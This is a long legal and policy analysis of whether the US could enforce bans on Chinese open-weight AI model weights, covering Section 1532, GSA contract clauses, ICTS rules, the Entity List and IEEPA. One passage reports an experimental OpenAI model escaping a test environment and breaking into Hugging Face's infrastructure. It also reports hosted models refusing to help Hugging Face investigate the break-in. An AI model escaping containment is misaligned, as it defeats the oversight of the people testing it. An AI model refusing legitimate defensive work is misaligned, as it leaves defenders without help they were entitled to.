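# Can Governments Enforce Bans on Foreign AI Model Weights?

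## Model weights and what a ban on them would have to do

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions using the fixed weights, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files, enough computing power and some free software can run the model.

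OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights secret. Most Chinese developers publish their weights on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download them. People often call such models "open source", but Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that most are only open-weight, meaning the developer releases the weights but not the training data or code. Since 2025, and with more urgency since July 2026, officials in Washington have discussed keeping Americans from using Chinese open-weight models. How far any government could enforce this depends a good deal on how people get the models.

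### Who receives the data, and who can cut off access

The simplest way to use DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese models, is through its developer's app or API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Either way, the developer receives the user's prompts on servers in China. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, emphasized this when he ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), his order cites the personal data that DeepSeek collects when users open accounts and the wide access that Chinese law gives the state to private companies' systems.

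When a developer runs a model itself, a government with authority over the developer can make it stop. In the clearest recent case, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so this single directive led it to withdraw the models for everyone. The department later reversed its decision.

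Companies other than the developer can run an open-weight model. A hosting provider downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access. When an American customer uses an American provider, its prompts go to that provider, and nothing goes to China unless the provider passes it on. DeepSeek could not shut down such a service, but an American agency with the right legal power could make the provider do so, since the provider is a business with an office and a bank account.

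Self-hosting removes the provider as well. The user runs the weights on computers it owns or rents, with no connection to the developer, and the prompts stay there. Hugging Face itself supplied an example in the summer of 2026. According to preliminary accounts that the Atlantic Council relays, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. When Hugging Face investigated, the hosted models it tried blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody outside the company was in a position to refuse. (A user who rents computers does depend on the landlord, but the landlord would have to know what was running on them.)

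The usual argument for a ban is that data could reach Beijing. That worry is strongest for the developer's own app, which is the easiest thing to block, and weakest for self-hosting, which is the hardest to find. A government that wants to stop self-hosting therefore needs a different reason, one that concerns the model itself. Mullin's order includes one, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", though most of the risks he lists concern data.

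### How one model turns into many

People usually modify published weights. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights for a new purpose by training it further. For example, a company might train a general model on several thousand of its own customer service exchanges. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the company can give the result a new name.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. The model still behaves much as before, but a program that compares files byte by byte would not match the quantized file to the original.

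Both methods produce what are called derivative models. In March 2026, Luong wrote that Hugging Face alone had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Distillation is different because no weights change hands. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it learns to imitate it. In 2025 DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 model to train smaller models to reason in a similar way. Some of these had begun as Qwen models and others as Llama models, which come from the American company Meta. The technique is standard, but American officials object to how Chinese developers allegedly got the outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. That accusation is one of the main grounds for proposals to restrict Chinese models,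 but it concerns how a developer made a model and doesn't help an inspector recognise that model on a server.

### Three kinds of ban and five working parts

The word "ban" covers rules of very different reach.

| Kind of ban | Who has to obey | What it leaves lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Private use outside government work |
| Hosting ban | Companies that distribute the model or sell access to it | Running a copy on one's own computers |
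| Use ban | Everyone, including private self-hosting users | Nothing, unless the law makes exceptions |

Any such ban needs a definition of the banned model, legal authority to forbid it, some control over supply, a way to detect breaches, and penalties. Mullin's order is a procurement ban, the kind for which these requirements are easiest to meet.

Its definition covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The last phrase includes derivatives, though how much of DeepSeek a product has to contain is open to argument. The legal power comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress wrote for the government's own purchases. Controlling supply means removing DeepSeek from agencies' lists of approved products and from the online markets where they shop. The government can rely on its suppliers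 for detection. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, on a similar order against a software company, explains that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must watch for new orders and make a "reasonable inquiry" into their use of the covered products. The government can always penalize a supplier by taking its business elsewhere.

A hosting ban cannot rely on contracts, but the companies it binds are at least visible, because they advertise. A use ban would lack even that advantage, because it would apply to people who have signed nothing, may hold copies from before the ban, and need not tell anyone what they run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the related point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then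 work only at the right chokepoints. In the Atlantic Council article, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras illustrates the difficulty by asking how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, to a model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative that somebody later hosts in Europe.

### July 2026

These questions had little practical importance until the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, weights), nearly three times as many as the company's models had a year earlier. Moonshot did not publish the weights until July 27. From then on, anyone who accepted the licence and had the considerable hardware required could run the model without Moonshot's help. Most of the public argument about a ban took place in the eleven days between the model's release and the publication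 of its weights.

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several measures with a similar effect in 2025, but colleagues who feared for innovation blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left. The report relies largely on unnamed sources, who described different plans. One described steady pressure through procurement rules and trade threats, and another described a campaign to publicise security flaws. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented. The evidence that a general ban was close is therefore thin, but companies that depended on the models acted before they knew whether one was coming.

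In a letter published on July 22, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that losing models that competitors abroad could still use would "function as a tax on intelligence". Two days later, 32 larger companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and OpenAI, published their own statement. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed a ban because defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, by Microsoft's count, reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

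The length of that list is weak evidence for the argument, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft rents out the servers, and the startups want cheap tokens. The list does show that a hosting ban or a use ban would meet organised and well-funded opposition at home. OpenAI's signature also fits poorly with a charge that David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had made on July 19. He said the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", and OpenAI was plainly one of the two he had in mind.

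Anthropic did not sign. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) summarises the separate position that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out on July 27. He opposed a blanket ban and wanted controls that depend on what a model can do and how people could misuse it. Lower-risk open models would stay available, while developers of systems capable of serious harm would face stricter evaluations. He also called for tighter limits on chips and for action against large-scale extraction of American models' outputs. Controls based on capability rather than nationality would still have to be enforced against copies already in circulation.

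### How much Americans use Chinese models

One measure of use is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its token traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage "among the top models" in 2026. These may not be shares of the same total. The second figure covers only the most popular models, so the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic could be a good deal lower. Figures of about 45 percent also circulate, and readers need to know what each figure is a share of to compare them.

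Neither figure is a share of American use, because OpenRouter has customers in many countries. It also counts tokens, so one programming agent running overnight can count for more than many people asking short questions. Its data exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably inflates the Chinese share. They also exclude self-hosting, which has the opposite effect.

Evidence from companies is patchier but more relevant. In a Y Combinator survey cited in the July 22 letter, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models to power their products, though that figure includes American models and covers only one accelerator's network. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese models were widely used across the economy and that much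 of this use was hard to track. Price helps explain their appeal. In January 2026, by Luong's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though the two had the same score on an independent index of ability.

### What is in force in December 2026

The United States has no general ban on hosting or using Chinese weights, but it does have procurement bans, and Mullin's order is the broadest at the federal level. The government published the order on October 20, 2026, months after it was issued. The notice gives a release date of July 24, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to June 26. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, so it does not cover Kimi or Qwen. Agencies can apply for exceptions. The order also excludes national security systems, but a December 2025 law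 had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

Private companies and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Some may stop anyway, as experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells to both government and private customers has an obvious reason to keep a single version of its product.

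Other measures that look like steps towards a ban target something other than the weights. As of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025, though not over distillation. Rules the administration issued in November restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). They may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect weights already on American computers. Congress has not settled the matter. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges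 lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

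## How a law can define the banned model

A ban has to define the model it covers in terms that a company can apply to the files on its servers and a court can apply later. Lawmakers can identify a model by its file or name, its developer, its country of origin, its capabilities in tests, or the purpose it was made for. American lawmakers have mostly used the developer and the country, but neither works well for a model that several companies have altered in turn.

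### File hashes and names

A law could define the banned model most exactly by listing the hashes of its files. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, and two different files practically never share one. The list would therefore cover almost nothing by mistake, but it would miss most of the files it was meant to cover, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Anyone who quantizes a model, fine-tunes it or saves it in another format creates a file that isn't on the list, and people could do this faster than a government could add hashes.

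Names are even easier to change. Perplexity, an American search company, altered DeepSeek's R1 model and called the result R1 1776, which a rule against models named "DeepSeek" would not cover. The same rule could cover a model whose American developer put "DeepSeek" in the name only to show where its training examples came from.

### Section 1532, a ban on one developer's models

The annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the clearest American example of defining a banned model by who developed it. The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

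Paragraph (a)(1) gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. Paragraph (a)(3)(A) forbids contractors to use it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. This section does not stop a contractor's marketing staff from using DeepSeek for work unrelated to the department.

The act defines "covered artificial intelligence" as any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. The term also includes AI developed by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20 percent. The act doesn't define "support", and the stake clause can be read in two ways. It may cover only the companies in which High Flyer holds that stake, or it may also cover companies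 that those companies own, fund or support. The second reading could include a startup that DeepSeek helped.

Because the law includes the word "successor," Congress doesn't have to amend it whenever DeepSeek releases a new version. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the word's scope is unclear. Since "developed by" comes after "successor," the natural reading is that DeepSeek must have developed the successor too.

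A definition by developer is easy to apply when the product carries the developer's name, and it works equally well for apps, APIs and downloaded weights. But it misses every other Chinese developer and covers harmless uses, such as reading scanned documents with a small DeepSeek model on an offline computer. The act's definition of AI also includes "techniques". In 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO, which many developers elsewhere have since adopted. Read literally, the section could cover an American model trained with GRPO, though a court would probably reject so broad a reading.

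Subsection (b) addresses some of the overreach by letting the Secretary grant case-by-case waivers for scientific research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and other operations, and "mission critical functions". Without the testing waiver, Pentagon analysts could not run DeepSeek's models to look for flaws that might justify banning them.

### The wider class of Chinese companies

Paragraph (a)(2) concerns a much larger group, and its wording is weaker. The Secretary "shall consider issuing" guidance to remove AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if the Secretary determines that it poses a risk to national security. A company can fall into this group in four ways:

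- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several of the government's trade and sanctions lists.
- It is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list.
- It is domiciled in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under the ownership, control or influence of such a nation, and nobody has taken adequate steps to limit this.

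Most Chinese developers meet at least one of these tests. But under paragraph (a)(3)(B), contractors must stop using such a company's AI only "if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance" about it. Until then, Section 1532 doesn't bar a contractor from using Qwen or Kimi on a Pentagon contract, although other rules or the contract itself may.

Published summaries overstate what the section bans. Freshfields lists all four tests as part of the definition of "Covered AI", as if the ban already applied to the whole group. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), written for members of Congress, likewise describes the section as prohibiting systems from covered nations. A contractor who relied on either would remove Qwen even though the section does not require it. Many contractors would remove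 it anyway, since a false statement to the government about compliance can cost far more than switching models.

There is little sign that the Secretary has issued the guidance. A contract clause would fit naturally into Part 240 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, which covers supply chain security. The department (now also called the Department of War) reissued that part twice in the summer of 2026. In June, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, 2026) implemented older bans on contracts with Chinese military companies and with firms that share their lobbyists. The office revised it in July, partly to comply with a court order. Neither covering memo lists Section 1532 among the laws it implements. This is only weak evidence that the guidance doesn't exist, because each memo introduces more than 60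 pages of rules and the Secretary could issue guidance in some other way. The mandatory ban on DeepSeek doesn't depend on a clause, since the act addresses contractors directly, but a contractor may never hear of the ban without one.

The July court order shows that a definition based on a list can lead to litigation. Alibaba had sued the department, and a federal court in California temporarily suspended the rule about lobbyists, one consequence of the company's place on the 1260H list. For all other purposes Alibaba remains a Chinese military company, so it is still in Section 1532's wider class. If it got off the list, its domicile would matter more. Alibaba's parent is a Cayman Islands company with headquarters in Hangzhou, and the act doesn't specify which place counts as its domicile.

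### Country of origin

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, has the broadest definition based on country of origin. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment.

Where a model was developed is a poor guide to who controls it. The bill's wording would not cover a model that a Chinese company trained with staff and computers in Singapore, but it could cover new work from an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft has such a laboratory, whose researchers devised the residual connection in 2015. This technique carries information past a layer of a neural network, and nearly every large language model now uses it. A ban on importing "intellectual property"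 of that kind would be hard to reconcile with ordinary research. It is also uncertain whether "importation" covers a copy that one American downloads from another American's server, or a derivative fine-tuned in Texas.

The No Adversarial AI Act is narrower and easier to follow. According to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), its bipartisan sponsors, including Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters, announced it on June 25, 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risks in what the government buys, would publish and regularly update a list of AI that foreign adversaries produced or developed. Federal agencies could not use the listed AI except for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions. Congress has not enacted this bill either.

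With a published list, a purchasing officer can see what to avoid without investigating who owns a company in Hangzhou, because the council would do that work once for everyone. But the list would lag behind releases, and the council would have to decide whether an entry for R1 also covered models that other people had made from R1. If it did not, the list would miss those models, which is the same weakness a list of names has.

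The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, began with the strictest test of origin and then loosened it. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The ban on components would have caught derivatives better than Section 1532, since Qwen's weights inside an American product would surely count. But the draft would also have excluded models from friendly countries, including those of the French company Mistral and perhaps Google's Gemini, part of which a team in London builds. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*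 (2026) points out that GSA never explained when a system counts as developed and produced in the United States.

In June GSA proposed a softer version, under which contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and free of foreign control (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) sets out the criteria, which excluded any "core model" developed by an entity under an adversary government's influence. Incidental foreign parts, including open-source ones, were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control. A Chinese model underneath an American product looks more like a core model than an incidental part, but contractors would have had to make that judgement themselves.

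Industry objected in particular to how the draft GSA clause treated open models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The draft required the main contractor to pass its obligations down to the model's developer, which PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called unworkable for open-weight developers. These developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so they have no contract with the companies that use them and little reason to sign one.

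GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the existing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data.

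The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause separates models by how much their developers publish. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public, and uses "Open-Weight Model" in its usual sense. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down to fully open models, but that open-weight models are not exempt.

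DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight, and so is Meta's Llama. The line between open-weight and fully open models therefore doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones. It makes some sense as a security measure, because outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering. The exception applies only to the terms that the main contractor must impose on others, and the main contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause.

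### Capability and purpose

A law could define the banned model by its tested capability, regardless of origin. Amodei's July 2026 proposal takes this approach. Such a law might cover every model that scores above a set threshold on a test of hacking or of knowledge useful for biological weapons.

Defining the banned model by its test score matches the danger better than defining it by country of origin, but the score depends on the tester. A model that fails a hacking task on the first attempt may succeed when the tester gives it better software tools or a hundred attempts. Fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold after it has officially tested below it, and whoever fine-tuned it may not know. The rule would miss a weak model with a hidden flaw, one of the risks Mullin cited against DeepSeek. It would also cover tools that defenders want, such as those Hugging Face wanted after its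 break-in.

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This presumption places extra duties on the developer but does not ban the model. Computation is easier to measure than capability if the developer reports it honestly, but a model distilled from a larger one can gain much of the larger model's ability with far less computation.

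A law can define the banned model by its purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to produce sexual images of children. The maximum sentence was five years. It is unclear whether the offence is in force yet.

This is a full use ban, since it covers a file on a private computer. The word "adapted" extends it to derivatives, so someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model to produce abuse images commits the offence, whatever the model's name or country of origin, while the developer of the ordinary model does not. The definition does not cover general models that can produce such images but were not designed to. It could also apply to people who test models to prevent abuse, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised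 developers and charities do such testing.

Defining a banned model by its purpose would do little against Chinese models. Prosecutors can prove purpose from the images used in training or from how a seller advertises the product. But Moonshot built Kimi to write code and answer questions, just as American companies did with their models, and the objection to it is about who made it.

### Three models under Section 1532

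Three cases show how much depends on the words "developed by". Two are real models from early 2025, and the last is hypothetical.

| Model | Starting weights | Who trained it further | Position under Section 1532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Meta's Llama | DeepSeek | Almost certainly covered |
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek's R1 | Perplexity | Unclear |
| An American company's model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | The company's own | The same company | Probably not covered |

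DeepSeek made the first model by training Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had produced with R1. Meta did nearly all the computing. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on the set three times, the total would be 24 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. But DeepSeek designed the training, produced the finished model and released it under its own name. The act doesn't require DeepSeek to have done all the work, so an argument that Meta "developed" this model would be weak.

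R1 1776 is the reverse case. Perplexity took DeepSeek's weights and trained them further so the model would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Arguably, Perplexity developed the result, so the act doesn't cover it. But a contractor who runs R1 1776 is also arguably running R1 with modest changes, and so using AI that DeepSeek developed. The act's purpose supports the second reading, because light further training may leave a hidden flaw in place.

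Comparison with other rules favours the first reading. The Pentagon's older restriction on Huawei and ZTE, which the same 2026 rules restate, covers any system that uses their equipment "as a substantial or essential component". Mullin's order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Section 1532 has no similar phrase, so a court could conclude that Congress left derivatives out. A cautious contractor would avoid R1 1776, but the government could not be confident of winning a case about it.

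The hypothetical company used DeepSeek only as a source of training examples, and its model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. The ordinary meaning of "developed by" does not cover this model. The government's best argument would be that the company had High Flyer's "support", but that is hard to maintain if the company only bought API access or downloaded R1, as anyone could. Mullin's broader phrase might well cover the model. Under GSA's March draft, coverage would have depended on whether training examples are a "component".

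A law can settle these cases in advance, but the answers depend on the test it uses. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of its provider. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Neither DeepSeek's work on Llama nor Perplexity's work on R1 comes close to that. A ban that used the same test would treat DeepSeek's modified Llama as Meta's model and R1 1776 as DeepSeek's.

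A drafter who cares mainly about hidden flaws could instead ban any model whose weights derive from a listed developer's, however many people have altered them since. That would cover R1 1776 but not the model trained only on outputs. If the ban also covered any model that a listed developer had altered, it would include the Llama model too. The drafter would still need a rule for merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of several others, because a banned model may account for only a twentieth of the average. If Alibaba were listed, the ban would cover more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face alone, many of them made by hobbyists who kept poor records of which models they started from.

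## The legal powers that could reach a downloaded model

Section 1532 binds only the Pentagon and its contractors. To keep other Americans from using a Chinese model, the government would need either a new law or an existing power that covers this use. The existing powers come from laws Congress wrote for trade, sanctions and emergencies, none of which mentions model weights. Whether one applies depends a good deal on whether an American is downloading the weights, selling access to them as a hosting provider, or running a copy downloaded long ago.

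| Power | Who may use it | New download | Hosting provider's service | Copy already held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTS rules | Commerce Department | Within the text | Within the text, with precedents for other products | Within the text, without precedent |
| Entity List | Commerce and other departments | No | No | No |
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA), including sanctions | President, usually through the Treasury | Unsettled | Yes for dealings with a sanctioned developer, otherwise unsettled | Unsettled |
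| EU AI Act | European Commission | Only through the developer | Mostly through the developer | No |

The ICTS rules get their authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), so any limit a court found in IEEPA would also apply to the rules.

### The ICTS rules

In May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over technology from foreign adversaries, a group that includes China, and authorised the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions in it. To act against a transaction under the resulting rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), the department must find that the product comes from a person whom an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and that the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk". Commerce can also allow a risky transaction on conditions.

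A transaction means "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology. Commerce revised the rules in December 2024 and explained in the Federal Register (2024) that importation includes electronic transmission and that "dealing in" includes receiving something for free. The department did not want to miss free services such as some antivirus scanners. It refused several companies' requests to delete "use" or limit the word to deliveries to consumers. The amended text, which AGORA's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, counts end users among the parties to a transaction and lists artificial intelligence among the technologies covered. Downloading Kimi K3 from a model hub falls well within this definition.

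There is a weaker but arguable case that the rules reach old copies. They apply to transactions since January 19, 2021, and Commerce treats new activity under an older contract as a new transaction, so running an old file today could be a new "use". But Commerce had purchase orders and software updates in mind, and nobody has tested the argument on a file that simply sits on a disk.

Unlike Section 1532, the rules also specify when a company falls under Chinese jurisdiction. It does if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. Alibaba's Cayman Islands parent would count because its headquarters are in Hangzhou.

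### One company, then a whole category

Commerce first used the power to prohibit a product in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* recounts that federal agencies and their contractors were already barred from using it. The ICTS order extended the restrictions to ordinary commerce. The *Final Determination* (2024) from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs both the ICTS programme and export controls, prohibited Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans from July 20. From September 29 Kaspersky could no longer send updates, and nobody in the United States could resell the software or build it into another product.

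The order covers software that Kaspersky developed "in whole or in part", including versions sold under another company's brand. A similar phrase in an order on DeepSeek would cover Perplexity's R1 1776, which may not be covered by the phrase "developed by" in Section 1532.

Americans who kept using Kaspersky after the order would face no legal penalty but would bear the risk themselves, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. Commerce could leave these users alone because an antivirus program is soon of little use without a constant supply of new virus signatures. Model weights keep working without updates, so a copy of Kimi K3 will do in 2028 what it did in 2026, although it will compare poorly with newer models. A similar order against a model would therefore stop American hosting providers from offering it, but people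 who host it themselves would still have a working product.

The reasons behind the order also apply poorly to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on both Russian law, which obliges Kaspersky to help the security services, and what Kaspersky's software could do. The software ran in the core of the operating system, could copy a user's files to servers within Russia's reach, and could let malware in if Kaspersky withheld an update. Chinese law would support a comparable finding about Moonshot, but Moonshot cannot do any of those things with weights on an American company's server.

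Commerce would have to rely on risks contained in the file. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, offers some evidence of such risks. For instance, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce would not need to prove that anyone had exploited the flaws, since it banned Kaspersky for what Russia could do with the software. It would still need to explain why the risk was unacceptable in, say, a program that sorts a shop's invoices.

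Acting against one company at a time is slow. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021, and Commerce issued its final order 34 months later. A case that took as long and ended in December 2026 would have had to start in early 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek released R1.

The second precedent addresses the problem of speed by covering a whole category of technology. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) banned certain car technology with a Chinese or Russian link, regardless of supplier. The rule took ten months from the first request for public comment. That request listed six vehicle systems, including batteries, but the bureau then narrowed the rule to cars' communication systems and self-driving software. The software bans start with model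 year 2027 and most of the hardware bans with model year 2030, so manufacturers had time to find other suppliers.

A similar rule for AI could cover the next Kimi model on the day of its release. The Just Security article proposes using government test results to decide which models, developers and uses the rule would restrict. The rule would most naturally target American hosting providers, just as the vehicle rule restricts importers and manufacturers but not people who drive cars containing Chinese software.

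The vehicle rule also excludes open-source software, as Wiley's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* notes. The exclusion applies only if anyone can read and reuse the full source code. Chinese developers who publish weights without the training code might not qualify for a similar exclusion, but they could argue that they do if a drafter copied it into an AI rule without adapting it.

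### The Entity List works in the other direction

By its terms, the Entity List restricts what people may export to a listed company. Cremean (2026), a law review article, describes export controls in general as limits on moving goods, technology and information across borders, for example to foreign countries and people. In July 2026 a source told Axios that putting Chinese AI laboratories on the list would "effectively cut off" American access to their models without a licence, but the list does not forbid Americans to download weights from a listed company, run them or sell access to them. A hosting provider might need a licence to send controlled technology to the developer, for instance while working with its engineers on a fault.

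Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but this has not cut off access to its models. Two American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated them, according to Just Security. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face announced this publicly. A listing may still put off cautious lawyers and customers, and there is no count of the companies that have avoided GLM because of it.

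Officials also floated what another commentary, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), calls "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 required a licence for exports to any foreign person, as Khawam describes. It worked because an American company controlled the models. No American company controls foreign weights in the same way, so it is hard to see how export controls would stop people from downloading them.

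The same commentary recommends the International Trade Commission for complaints that a Chinese developer stole American technology. The commission can exclude infringing imports and order companies to stop selling those already in the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held, in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers material things and not data sent electronically. Unless Congress changes the statute, the commission could block imports of hard drives containing model weights, but not downloads of the weights.

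### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

IEEPA itself is much broader. Once the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It lists "holding" and "use" as well as importing, so its wording could cover a copy that an American downloaded years ago.

Congress limited this power with the Berman Amendment of 1988, which it widened in 1994. Under the amendment, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", regardless of format or means of transmission. The examples in the statute include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

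Courts relied on the exemption to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app, and the Commerce Department then ordered app stores to stop offering it and American companies to stop hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban that September. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the wider restrictions, including the one on hosting, and Nichols did the same in December.

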